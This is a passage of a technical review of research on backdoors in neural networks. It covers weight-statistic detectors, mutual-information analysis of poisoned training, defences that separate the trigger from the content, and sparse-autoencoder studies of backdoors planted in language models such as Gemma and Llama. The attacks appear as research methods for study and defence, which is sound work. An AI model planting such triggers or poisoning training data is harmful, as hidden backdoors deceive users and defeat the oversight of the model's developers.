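TrojAI's final report covers a much broader kind of weight analysis. Reese and colleagues conclude that it was fast and worked best on smaller models that had a reference set available, but weakened considerably on large, complex architectures. Searching for the trigger took far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

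The report describes the row-average test of Fields and colleagues, whose group took part in the programme, but doesn't give its round-by-round results. It does give such results for two methods that use weights from the whole network. One team computed statistics for many layers, such as the mean, spread and largest singular values (measures of a weight matrix's main directions), and trained a classifier on these statistics from networks known to be clean or backdoored. Another team subtracted the weights of a reference model, selected the 25 most informative groups of weights and trained a linear classifier on them. The table shows each method's AUC by round, using the basic configuration of the linear classifier.

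| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | – | 0.99 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – |

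Most of the scores are high, but methods that scored well in one round of a task did not always do so in later rounds. The linear classifier's score fell from 0.96 to chance level between two rounds of object detection, while the best competing method still reached 0.93. The score for the weight statistics fell from 0.99 to 0.72 between the last two rounds of malware detection.

These scores provide little evidence about cross-class cooperation. A trained classifier can use any difference between the clean and backdoored networks in its reference set, and most of these tasks do not involve poisoned photographs from many classes. The linear classifier also benefits when all the networks in a round are fine-tuned versions of the same public model, because subtracting that model leaves mainly the changes made in fine-tuning. Without a common starting point, the same feature may be the third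 neuron in one network and the three-hundredth in another. In a separate collection of networks trained from random weights, the basic configuration had an AUC of 0.54 on MNIST and 0.44 on GTSRB. Sorting the weights by size, which removes the effect of their order, raised these values to 0.87 and 0.90.

Reese and colleagues attribute the effect of size to spare capacity. A small network needs most of its weights for its task, so a backdoor requires conspicuous changes. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to a strong response to the trigger. With the same data set and type of trigger, detection was less accurate for larger models. They caution that larger models also yield more statistics, so the detector needs more reference models to avoid overfitting, and that architectures differ in more than size. ResNets, for example, may show clearer signs of a backdoor than VGG networks.

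Even when it works, weight analysis gives only a probability that a network has a backdoor. It does not recover the trigger, and natural outliers in a clean network can also produce a high score. One of the TrojAI teams therefore suggests using weight analysis to screen large numbers of models quickly, then searching for a trigger in those it flags.

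## What mutual information shows during training

Weight statistics describe a network after training. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information about each poisoned image the network kept during training. Their method uses the information bottleneck, a theory that describes learning as a trade-off between discarding information about the input and keeping what predicts the label. The estimates bear on cross-class cooperation because a feature of the source class can help the target class only if it reaches the last layer.

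### What a layer keeps of the image

Let $X$ be the input image, $Y$ its label and $T$ the penultimate features. $I(X;T)$ is the information that the features retain about the image, and $I(T;Y)$ is the information they carry about the label. In this theory, the best features are those that minimise

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much information about the label is worth relative to the cost of retaining the image.

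A small example has eight equally likely photographs, four of stop signs and four of speed-limit signs. If each photograph has recognisably different features, $I(X;T)$ is ln 8, or 2.08 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and $I(T;Y)$ is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If all the stop signs share one set of features and all the speed-limit signs share another, both quantities are 0.69 nats. In the second case, the layer keeps only the label information, which is better according to the theory. Neither quantity separates synergy from redundancy among the features, because $T$ is a single variable in both.

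### Why the measurement needs noise

In an ordinary network, $I(X;T)$ does not change during training. The same image always produces the same activations, and two different images almost never produce identical ones, so the activations identify the image even when they look similar. With $n$ images, $I(X;T)$ is ln $n$, which is 10.8 nats for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) proves this for activation functions that always increase with their input. For inputs that vary continuously, the value is infinite. The paper also reports that, in a digit classifier, knowing only whether each activation was positive or negative was enough to distinguish almost all of the 10,000 test images, in every layer and throughout training.

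Earlier studies estimated $I(X;T)$ by rounding the activations into bins, and reported that it first rises and then falls as a network learns. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the rise and fall came from the rounding. The binned estimate tracks clustering because, as the activations for images of a class move closer together, more of them land in the same bin.

The remedy is to add random noise to the activations while the network trains and runs. Images with nearly equal features then become indistinguishable, and $I(X;T)$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups that remain distinguishable. A fall in $I(X;T)$ then reflects real clustering. However, the noise also changes the network. In the digit classifier of Goldfeld and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the number of errors at about 50, while 0.2 raised it to 86 and 0.5 to 2,200. With strong noise, $I(X;T)$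 also stopped tracking clustering, because the noise made images of the same class indistinguishable before training had moved their features closer together.

### How InfoNCE estimates the quantity

An exact calculation is still out of reach, since an image has thousands of pixels and the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 has 512 features. Liu and colleagues therefore used InfoNCE, which turns the problem into a matching game. A small additional network, the critic, gives a score $f(x,t)$ to every combination of an image and a list of features. It sees $K$ images with their $K$ lists and learns to give the matching pairs high scores. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, proved that the result never exceeds the true mutual information on average:

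$$I(X;T) \geq \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{f(x_i,t_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x_i,t_j)}}\right]$$

If the critic matches every pair with certainty, each fraction equals $K$ and the estimate is $\ln K$. The estimate can't go any higher, however much information the features contain. *Rethinking InfoNCE* (2021) counts only the non-matching samples, called negatives, so it gives the maximum as $\ln(N+1)$ for $N$ negatives. Liu and colleagues used 512 negatives for $I(X;T)$ and 256 for the predictions, which makes the maximums 6.24 and 5.55 nats.

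The estimate falls short well before it reaches the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, derived a tighter limit. In nats, for a true value $I$, it is

$$I - \ln\left(\frac{e^{I}-1}{K}+1\right)$$

In their example, the true value is 2 bits, but the InfoNCE estimate can be at most 1.19 bits with $K=4$ and 1.93 bits with $K=64$. With 512 negatives, the estimates for true values of 6 and 8 nats could be no higher than 5.4 and 6.1 nats. Large differences between classes would therefore look small. Ryu and colleagues conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information and propose a modified version.

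A weak critic lowers the estimate further. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), a simple InfoNCE estimator returned between 0.6 and 0.9 on six artificial problems whose true mutual information was 1.02. A low estimate can therefore mean that the features retain little information or that the critic failed to detect what they retain.

### The networks and the checks

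Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 and on 4,000 images per digit from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 after the activation functions. This noise level is not comparable with those of Goldfeld and colleagues, whose digit classifier kept its activations between −1 and 1. ResNet-18 uses ReLU, so its activations can grow large enough to reduce the noise's effect.

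Of the six attacks, BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the label-consistent attack appeared in earlier sections. The other two are Adap-Blend, a variant of Blend designed to stop poisoned images from forming a separate cluster, and FTrojan, which hides the trigger in an image's frequency components. The dirty-label attacks poisoned 10% of each class, and some also ran at 1%. The label-consistent attack poisoned 25% or 10% of the target class, which is 2.5% or 1% of all images.

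The paper estimates mutual information separately for four groups, because a single estimate for the whole data set would mix poisoned and clean images. The groups are: the poisoned examples, the clean examples of the target class, a proportional mix of both, and each of the other classes. All the labels within a group are the same, which makes $I(T;Y)$ zero, so the paper replaces it with $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$, where $Y_{\text{pred}}$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes. The measurements cover four phases of training. $I(X;T)$ rises quickly in early learning, peaks in the transition phase and falls in the compression phase, and the network converges in the last phase.

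The estimator was tested on quantities with known values or limits in a CIFAR-10 network with 10% Blend poisoning. $B$ indicates whether an image contains the trigger.

| Quantity | Estimate (nats) | Known value or limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| $I(X;B)$: image and trigger presence | 0.3208 | at most 0.3251 |
| $I(B;Y)$: trigger presence and label | 0.1929 | 0.1936 |
| $I(B;Y_{\text{pred}})$: trigger presence and predicted probabilities | about 0.3025 | at most 0.3251 |
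| $I(X;Y_{\text{pred}})$: image and predicted probabilities | about 1.9 | at least 1.3262 |

The last limit is the information a network needs to be right 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues report elsewhere that their networks are over 90% accurate, which would raise the limit to 1.72 nats. The estimate exceeds that too.

These are good results, but three of the four rows concern a binary variable with about a third of a nat of information. Most of the argument depends on $I(X;T)$, which measures the information shared between thousands of pixels and hundreds of noisy features, and there is no known value to compare its estimates with. The only check on them was that they never fell below $I(X;Y_{\text{pred}})$, as theory requires, and an estimate could pass that check and still be far too low.

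The third row shows that the network's predicted probabilities distinguish most triggered images from clean images of the target class, even though the network gives both the same label. Liu and colleagues do not point this out. The label shares only 0.194 nats with the trigger, because clean images of the target class have the same label as the poisoned ones. The predicted probabilities share about 0.30 nats with the trigger.

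### Findings for each attack

The table summarises the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues describe the course of training for only four of the attacks.

| Attack | $I(X;T)$ of the poisoned examples | $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ of the poisoned examples at the end | Position among the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Above the clean classes, even after compression | Close to clean examples | Separate cluster from early on, later divided into sub-clusters |
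| Blend | Low throughout, almost zero at the end | Below clean examples | Small, compact and detached cluster |
| WaNet | Like clean examples at first, then a moderate drop to a level above Blend | Below clean examples | Mixed with clean examples at first, later a loose cluster |
| Label-consistent | Below the clean examples | Slightly below clean examples | Scattered at first, then merged into the target class |

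They attribute the high value for BadNets to "dual" encoding, in which the network learns the patch quickly but also retains the image's original content, so it has more to store. For Blend, they argue that the overlay damages the content of the whole image and that the network keeps only the trigger. WaNet's slight warp leaves the content intact, so the network discards less of it.

The high value for BadNets must come from the images' original content, because the patch is the same in every poisoned image and so adds nothing to $I(X;T)$ within the group. The poisoned group contains images from all ten classes, whereas each clean group contains only one. If the features still reveal the original class, this alone can add up to ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A fairer comparison would use a group of clean images from all ten classes.

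The difference between the attacks is more solid evidence, because the poisoned groups for Blend and WaNet are mixed in the same way as those for BadNets but end up with lower mutual information. Much of the source content apparently reaches the last layer in the BadNets networks, while hardly any does in the Blend networks. Cross-class cooperation within a triggered image is therefore possible for BadNets but could contribute little to Blend, where the features of a triggered bird and a triggered truck are nearly the same.

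$I(X;T)$ doesn't measure whether the surviving content helps the target. The two backdoored traffic-sign networks from the first section have identical penultimate features and differ only in the weights that follow, so $I(X;T)$ is the same for both. Yet the octagon helps the target in one network, while in the other it works against the target and the trigger outweighs it.

The results for the label-consistent attack are less clear. Liu and colleagues write in their discussion of the curves that the poisoned examples retain less information than clean ones because the network comes to rely on the patch. But they also write, when discussing the clusters, that merging into the target class increases $I(X;T)$ for the same examples. Each statement could be true of a different phase, but Liu and colleagues do not say so.

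Their reading of $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ as confidence is also doubtful. Suppose a network gives the target class a probability of 99.9% for every poisoned image. The network is very confident, but its output is always the same, so $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ within the group is close to zero. A less confident network whose probabilities range from 60% to 99% would have a higher value. The low value for Blend may therefore mean that the trigger produces nearly the same confident prediction every time. This would fit both the compact cluster and the check in which the probabilities revealed most triggers.

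The clusters come from t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The sizes of clusters on such a map and the distances between them are unreliable, and Liu and colleagues do not support the maps with distances measured in the original feature space. Comparing an image's features with and without the trigger shows more directly how much content survives. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) makes this comparison using the mutual information between the two sets of features.

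Some patterns also depend on the architecture. In VGG16, the poisoned BadNets examples differed less from clean ones in $I(X;T)$, and $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ stayed higher for Blend and WaNet. Halving the noise to 0.2 raised all the values but did not change the patterns, which suggests that the patterns do not depend on a particular noise level.

### The stealth score

Liu and colleagues condense these measurements into a score for how far a backdoor makes the target class deviate from the other classes. At each selected epoch $e$ (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they average the values of the other classes and compute the distance from that average for three subsets $k$ of the target class: the clean examples, the poisoned examples and all examples.

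$$\Delta^{(e,k)}_{I(X;T)} = \left|MI^{(e)}_{I(X;T)}(0,k) - AvgMI^{(e)}_{I(X;T)}\right|$$

Class 0 is the target. They do the same for $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$, after rescaling all values to a common range, and average everything:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{2|\mathcal{E}||\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}}\left(\Delta^{(e,k)}_{I(X;T)}+\Delta^{(e,k)}_{I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})}\right)$$

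$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of selected epochs and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of three subsets. A lower score means a stealthier attack. The next table gives the scores, with their $I(X;T)$ and $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$ halves in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | SVHN, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.28 (0.39, 0.17) | 0.48 (0.47, 0.49) | 0.53 (0.59, 0.47) |
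| Blend | 0.44 (0.39, 0.50) | 0.54 (0.71, 0.37) | 0.62 (0.52, 0.71) |
| WaNet | 0.40 (0.33, 0.47) | 0.54 (0.52, 0.56) | 0.58 (0.49, 0.68) |
| Adap-Blend | 0.47 (0.53, 0.42) | – | – |
| FTrojan | 0.55 (0.42, 0.68) | – | – |
| Label-consistent (25%, 10% and 25% of the target class) | 0.53 (0.59, 0.46) | 0.46 (0.42, 0.51) | 0.49 (0.49, 0.49) |

The visible BadNets patch has the lowest score of the dirty-label attacks in all three settings. FTrojan, whose images look almost identical to the originals, has the highest score on CIFAR-10 at 10%, the only setting that includes it. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attack that is obvious to a person can be inconspicuous inside the network, because training integrates a simple, fixed patch "seamlessly".

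The table supports this only in part. The label-consistent attack scores lower than BadNets in two of the three settings: CIFAR-10 at 1%, where both attacks poison the same number of images, and SVHN, where the label-consistent attack poisons only a quarter as many. BadNets never has the lowest value for $I(X;T)$, and on SVHN it has the highest. Its clear lead on CIFAR-10 at 10% comes from $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$, the quantity whose meaning is less certain. The table gives one value per attack and setting and does not show how much it varies between training runs, so a gap as small as that between 0.46 and 0.48 may be due to chance.

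The score is also inconsistent with the clusters. A class may have an ordinary amount of information and still occupy an unusual place among the features. The poisoned BadNets examples form a separate cluster, which is hard to describe as seamless integration, and a defender looking for separate clusters would probably find them. The label-consistent examples merge into the target class, but their score on CIFAR-10 at the higher poisoning rate is almost twice that of BadNets.

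BadNets also shows the smallest rise in Xu et al.'s relationship values, on all three of their data sets. Xu et al. and Liu et al. measured different quantities, however, so the two results may not support each other. Xu et al. measured the response of the target class to pairs of images in finished networks without noise, while Liu et al. measured variation within groups of images during training. If relationship values grew with the amount of source content that survives in poisoned images, BadNets should have a higher value than WaNet, but its value is lower.

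### A decisive trigger can almost vanish in an average

The information in the presence of a trigger can't exceed the entropy of $B$, which is 0.325 nats at a poisoning rate of 10% and 0.056 nats at 1%. The trigger provides even less information about the label, 0.194 nats at 10% and 0.023 nats at 1%. As in the earlier calculation for 75 poisoned images, these averages are small only because the trigger is rare. It still determines the prediction for almost every image that contains it.

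In the experiments with a poisoning rate of 1%, the $I(X;T)$ of the target class as a whole became nearly indistinguishable from that of the other classes. Only 9% of the images with the target label are poisoned at this rate, compared with about 53% at a rate of 10%, where any peculiarity of the poisoned images dominates the class. The InfoNCE errors of 0.1 to 0.4 on artificial problems are also larger than the most the trigger's presence could contribute at the 1% rate.

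Liu and colleagues suggest that defenders could monitor mutual information while a network trains. A defender can't use two of the three subsets in their score, because that requires knowing which examples are poisoned, and a defender who knew that could delete them. The remaining subset, all examples with the target label, has the weakest signal at low poisoning rates. The table also has no score for a network trained on clean data. Some classes are more varied than others, so even a clean network would have a score above zero, and a defender can't set a threshold without knowing how high that score gets.

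The method requires checkpoints from the training run, the training data, and a network trained with noise in its activations, so someone who downloads a finished network can't use it. It is useful instead for comparing attacks under controlled conditions.

### Defences that separate the trigger from the content

Other researchers minimise mutual information. In *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) aimed to train a clean network on poisoned data without knowing which images are poisoned. They treat the attack as a confounder, a hidden common cause that both adds the trigger to the image and changes the label. This creates a link between trigger and label that has nothing to do with the object in the picture. Abbasi and colleagues count this approach among the promising families of defence.

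The method trains two networks. The first trains on the poisoned data for only about five epochs, which is long enough to learn the trigger but too short to learn the ordinary classes well. The second should learn everything except what the first one knows. If $R$ stands for the penultimate features of the first network and $Z$ for those of the second, the aim is to minimise

$$\beta\, I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y) + I(Z;R)$$

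The first two terms are the information bottleneck again, with $\beta$ now multiplying the other term. The third penalises any information that the two networks share.

In practice the method does not compute any of these three terms. A penalty on the size of the features replaces the first, and the usual classification loss replaces the second. For the third, an additional network tries to distinguish matching pairs of $Z$ and $R$ from shuffled ones, and the second network learns to make this impossible. The loss for this contest comes from a method that measures a different kind of distance between distributions. Each image also receives a weight:

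$$w(x) = \frac{L_1(x)}{L_1(x)+L_2(x)}$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are the classification losses of the first and second network. A poisoned image might have losses of 0.01 and 2, which gives it a weight of 0.005. A clean image with losses of 1.5 and 1 has a weight of 0.6. Poisoned images therefore have little effect on the second network's training, and this weighting may provide much of the protection even without the term for shared information.

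With 10% of the data poisoned, the defence cut the average attack success rate from over 99% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, 1.8% on German traffic signs and 0.9% on a subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images averaged 87.0%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training on clean data. The defence was weaker against WaNet, which succeeded 4.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, and against a clean-label attack that overlays a wave pattern, which succeeded 5.4% of the time on traffic signs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network has trouble capturing these subtler triggers, so the second doesn't learn to avoid them.

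The first network's loss on poisoned images was close to zero after five epochs, when it was still learning the clean ones. Liu and colleagues also found that networks learn poisoned examples early. The features of the source classes are still poorly developed at this stage, so the trigger can hardly depend on strong support from them, though cooperation between the trigger and these features could still develop later in training.

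A low attack success rate means only that triggered images no longer end up in the target class. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind Control through Causal Inference* that methods for training clean networks on poisoned data usually fail to restore the correct label. If the trigger and the image content were fully separate, removing the trigger should leave the content usable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues show a t-SNE map in which poisoned images lie close to their true class, but the map covers only BadNets on CIFAR-10.

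*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) uses mutual information to decide what to keep from a backdoored encoder, a network that supplies features for other networks to build on. Its method, MIMIC, measures the mutual information between each layer's output and the encoder's final features, uses it to locate the harmless knowledge, and transfers that knowledge to a new encoder. Even if this succeeds, it would not reveal how the trigger works.

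### Source and target information in 3D reconstruction

In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly examine how the original content and the attacker's target interact in a different kind of network, an autoencoder for point clouds. A point cloud is a set of points on the surface of a three-dimensional object. The autoencoder compresses the object into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and reconstructs the object from it. A backdoored autoencoder is meant to reconstruct ordinary objects faithfully but turn any object with the trigger into a shape the attacker chose, such as a computer monitor.

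In these networks, the source content makes the target harder to reconstruct. When the trigger deformed the object only slightly, the autoencoder tended to reconstruct the original object. Larger deformations left less of the original geometry, and the output shifted towards the target shape. The latent codes of triggered objects also formed sub-clusters by source class, much like the BadNets examples of Liu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues model the latent code of a triggered object as the sum of a target part, an offset that depends on the source class, and noise. In this model, the offset carries information about the source and makes the target part harder to recover.

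This competition is the opposite of the cooperation that Xu and colleagues describe, but Yang and colleagues found it in an autoencoder. An autoencoder has to reproduce a whole shape, so any leftover geometry can spoil the result, whereas a classifier can tolerate a good deal of source content because it only needs the target logit to exceed the others. Yang and colleagues also stress that the two differ, arguing that a classifier can fit clean and poisoned data separately while an autoencoder has to represent both in one shared space. They did not run the same measurements on a classifier, so their result is not evidence against cooperation in backdoored classifiers.

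## Tracing the trigger's effect by attribution and intervention

Mutual information and weight statistics show what correlates with a backdoor. To find out what causes a triggered input to be classified as the target class, researchers have to change the input or the network and observe the output. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed both the input and the network in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*. They planted backdoors in three language models by fine-tuning them on news articles sorted by topic (AG News), film reviews (SST-2) and safety-related requests (LLM-LAT). The trigger was a rare word, an ordinary phrase or a particular sentence style.

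### Four combinations of model and text

For each backdoor, the method requires a clean twin of the poisoned model. Both models process the same texts with and without the trigger, which gives four combinations. In the formulas below, the first letter stands for the model (clean or poisoned) and the second for the text (clean or triggered). For each combination, Zeng and colleagues calculate the margin $g$, which is the target class's logit minus the source class's logit. They then split the backdoor's total effect on the margin into a trigger effect, a weight effect and an interaction:

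$$g_{PT} - g_{CC} = (g_{CT} - g_{CC}) + (g_{PC} - g_{CC}) + I$$

$$I = g_{PT} - g_{PC} - g_{CT} + g_{CC}$$

The second line has the same form as the two-player interaction formula, but its players are the trigger and the poisoned weights, so it does not measure whether two features of the text interact.

In the dirty-label attack on Gemma-2-9B-IT with AG News, the trigger phrase and the poisoned weights together raised the margin by 18.7 logits. The phrase alone raised the clean model's margin by 0.5, and the poisoned weights alone changed the margin on clean text by 0.0. The remaining 18.2 logits, or 97.0%, came from the interaction between the two, which appeared only when the poisoned model received the phrase. The interaction made up 89.1% of the shift for the style trigger and 86.6% for the rare word.

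Any well-made backdoor should have a large interaction of this kind, because the phrase has no special meaning for the clean model and the attacker wants the poisoned model to treat clean text normally. The weight effect is more informative about cross-class cooperation. If poisoned training makes the source class's features support the target, the margin should rise on clean text too. The table applies the formula to the two backdoored traffic-sign networks from the first section, with the network without a backdoor as the clean twin.

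| Change in the margin | Sticker outweighs the octagon | Octagon cooperates | Phrase, measured | Style, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger effect | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Weight effect | 0 | +4.5 | +0.0 | +1.4 |
| Interaction | +8 | +2 | +18.2 | +13.7 |
| Total | +8 | +6.5 | +18.7 | +15.4 |

In the cooperating network, more than two thirds of the shift is present without the sticker. The language models resemble the other network. Their largest weight effect, for the rare word, was only 2.9 of about 27 logits. This small effect is some of the most direct evidence against the mild form of cooperation, in which ordinary source-class features push towards the target on clean inputs. It doesn't exclude source-class features that help the target only when the trigger is present, because their effect would be part of the interaction.

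The evidence also comes from a different setting than the claim. Xu and colleagues, who made the claim, trained image classifiers on poisoned images from many classes, while Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned large language models and describe poisoned texts from a source class. The published decomposition covers only dirty-label attacks.

A defender with a suspicious model normally has neither a clean counterpart nor the trigger, and can't calculate the margin without the trigger and the target class. The design therefore can't detect unknown backdoors, though it can explain one that is already known.

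### Sparse autoencoders and the roles of features

To find out which parts of the model produce the interaction, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A language model passes a list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to the list. A single number in this list rarely has one clear meaning, because the model mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that translates the list into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the original list by adding up the fixed directions assigned to the active features. The autoencoder for Gemma had about 131,000 features, of which an average of 63 were active at a time in one version and 109 in another.

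A feature's contribution to the margin is its activation multiplied by how strongly its direction favours the target over the source. This resembles the contribution of a penultimate-layer feature in an image classifier. This measure includes only the feature's direct effect on the output and omits its effects through later layers.

Zeng and colleagues selected the 60 or so features whose contributions changed most between the clean model on clean text and the poisoned model on triggered text. They then sorted these features into four roles:

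- Interaction features are more than twice as active for triggered text in the poisoned model as in any other combination.
- Suppressed features are active in the other three combinations but almost silent for triggered text in the poisoned model.
- Weight-modified features are more than twice as active in the poisoned model as in the clean one, with or without the trigger.
- Mixed features are all the rest. They are typically active on clean text and become more active when the backdoor operates.

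The table shows the mean activations of one example of each. The last column applies the interaction formula to these activations.

| Role | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, triggered text | Poisoned model, clean text | Poisoned model, triggered text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | +13.8 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −12.3 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | +25.7 |
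| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | +0.3 |

The names are slightly misleading, because the mixed feature has a larger interaction than the "interaction" feature. It is not classed as an interaction feature because its activation does not quite double. The roles therefore describe how specialised a feature is for the backdoor, and features in three of the four roles can contribute to the non-additive part of the shift.

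The suppressed feature made the largest contribution of the four examples, 5.47 logits, by becoming inactive. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such features normally support the source class. In the traffic-sign example, an octagon feature would drop to zero when the sticker appears, removing support for "stop" without adding any for "speed limit".

The next table shows how many of the selected features had each role in the AG News attacks on Gemma.

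| Attack | Interaction | Mixed | Suppressed | Weight-modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, rare word | 35 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Dirty-label, phrase | 27 | 9 | 19 | 5 |
| Dirty-label, style | 29 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Clean-label, rare word | 10 | 26 | 6 | 18 |
| Clean-label, phrase | 12 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| Clean-label, style | 16 | 23 | 13 | 8 |

Across all three models and data sets, interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, making up 47.0% of the selected features overall, and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label settings, making up 45.9%.

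In Xu and colleagues' explanation, dirty labels bring features of other classes into the target class, so dirty-label backdoors should make the most use of ordinary features. But the dirty-label backdoors here relied mainly on features that were almost inactive without the backdoor, while the clean-label backdoors made more use of ordinary ones. However, Zeng and colleagues did not determine what most of the mixed features represent. Some might belong to the source class and others to the target class or to no class in particular, so the number of mixed features is not a count of cooperating features.

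The exact proportions are also unreliable. With Llama, raising the factor that defines an interaction feature from 2 to 2.5 increased the share of these features in dirty-label attacks from 48.7% to 92.2%. A stricter threshold can only reduce the number of features that qualify, so the published rule cannot have produced this increase from the same features. With Gemma, using a different autoencoder of the same size narrowed the gap between dirty-label and clean-label attacks to 35.6% against 29.8%. Dirty-label attacks had the larger share in every variation that Zeng and colleagues tried, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

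Zeng and colleagues use the difference to explain why defences for language models tend to work against only one kind of poisoning. On Llama, two defences that look for separable traces of the trigger, BEEAR and CRoW, reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6%, but clean-label attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. With RepGuard, which reshapes the model's internal representations, the success rates were 91.7% for dirty-label attacks and 30.6% for clean-label attacks. The explanation is plausible, but they did not check which features each defence changes.

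### Clamping features to clean values

Attribution only identifies the features associated with the shift. To test whether they cause it, Zeng and colleagues clamped features while running the poisoned model, overwriting their activations with values from either the original model before fine-tuning or a clean fine-tuned one. They left all other features alone and added back the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the result.

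They chose features by how much their activations shifted, not by their role. For each feature, they took the difference between its average activation on the inputs to be protected and its average on a small set of clean texts, and divided it by the feature's usual variation. They then clamped the features with the largest values. This method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target class, but the difference will be small if only a few of the inputs contain the trigger.

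With the original model as the reference, clamping reduced the success rate of the phrase attack on Gemma with AG News from 100% to 1.8%. The highest remaining rate on AG News and SST-2 was 15.2%. Clamping worked less well on LLM-LAT, where the worst cases included all three clean-label attacks on Gemma, which still succeeded 22.4% to 28.2% of the time, and the dirty-label style attack on Llama, at 23.7%. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, no attack succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. Accuracy on clean text was at most 4.1 percentage points lower than a clean model's when the original model was the reference, and at most 0.8 points lower when the fine-tuned model was.

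These results confirm that the backdoor's effect passes through features that the autoencoder can identify, but they do not confirm the four roles, because the roles were not used to select the features. Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest attack success they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and a defender without triggered examples could not tune the method that way. They do not report a control that clamps the same number of randomly chosen active features. This control would be useful because copying enough activations from a clean model should make any poisoned model behave more like the clean one.

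### Removing neurons, directions and connections

Researchers had already removed backdoors from image classifiers by deleting parts of the network. Such experiments can show that a few parts are necessary for the backdoor, but they often can't rule out cooperation between features. In the traffic-sign example, deleting the sticker feature restores the correct prediction in both backdoored networks. "Stop" then leads by 6 logits in the network where the sticker outweighed the octagon and by 1.5 in the cooperating one. Only the size of this lead distinguishes the two networks, and studies of this kind usually report only the predictions.

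In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) treated neurons as the players in a game whose reward is the attack success rate. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so the researchers first reconstructed one with the same kind of search as Neural Cleanse. They then deleted neurons one at a time, recorded how much each deletion lowered the attack success rate, and averaged each neuron's results over 50 random orders to approximate its Shapley value. Finally, they deleted the highest-ranked neurons, about 1% of the total, and briefly retrained the network on one clean image per class.

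The table compares the results with Fine-Pruning, an earlier method that ranks neurons by how active they are on clean images. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then the attack success rate.

| Attack and data set | Before | Shapley pruning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% / 99.6% | 85.6% / 0.1% | 35.4% / 10.2% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 97.0% / 99.6% | 96.9% / 0.5% | 96.3% / 6.2% |
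| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.2% / 98.1% | 97.5% / 0.9% | 37.9% / 10.8% |
| BadNets, GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 95.2% / 100% | 92.3% / 0.5% | 17.0% / 0.8% |

Fine-Pruning removed about a quarter of the neurons. It probably lost much of its accuracy because there was so little clean data that many healthy neurons stayed inactive.

Guan and colleagues say that their method takes interactions between neurons into account, but it does so only in a limited sense, because a neuron's Shapley value includes its share of the interactions without showing them separately. To save time, they ignored a neuron's effect once the attack success rate fell below a threshold such as 20%. Since the rate fell sharply after a few deletions, the ranking mostly reflects what a neuron does in a nearly complete network, so it reveals little about neurons that could support the target by themselves.

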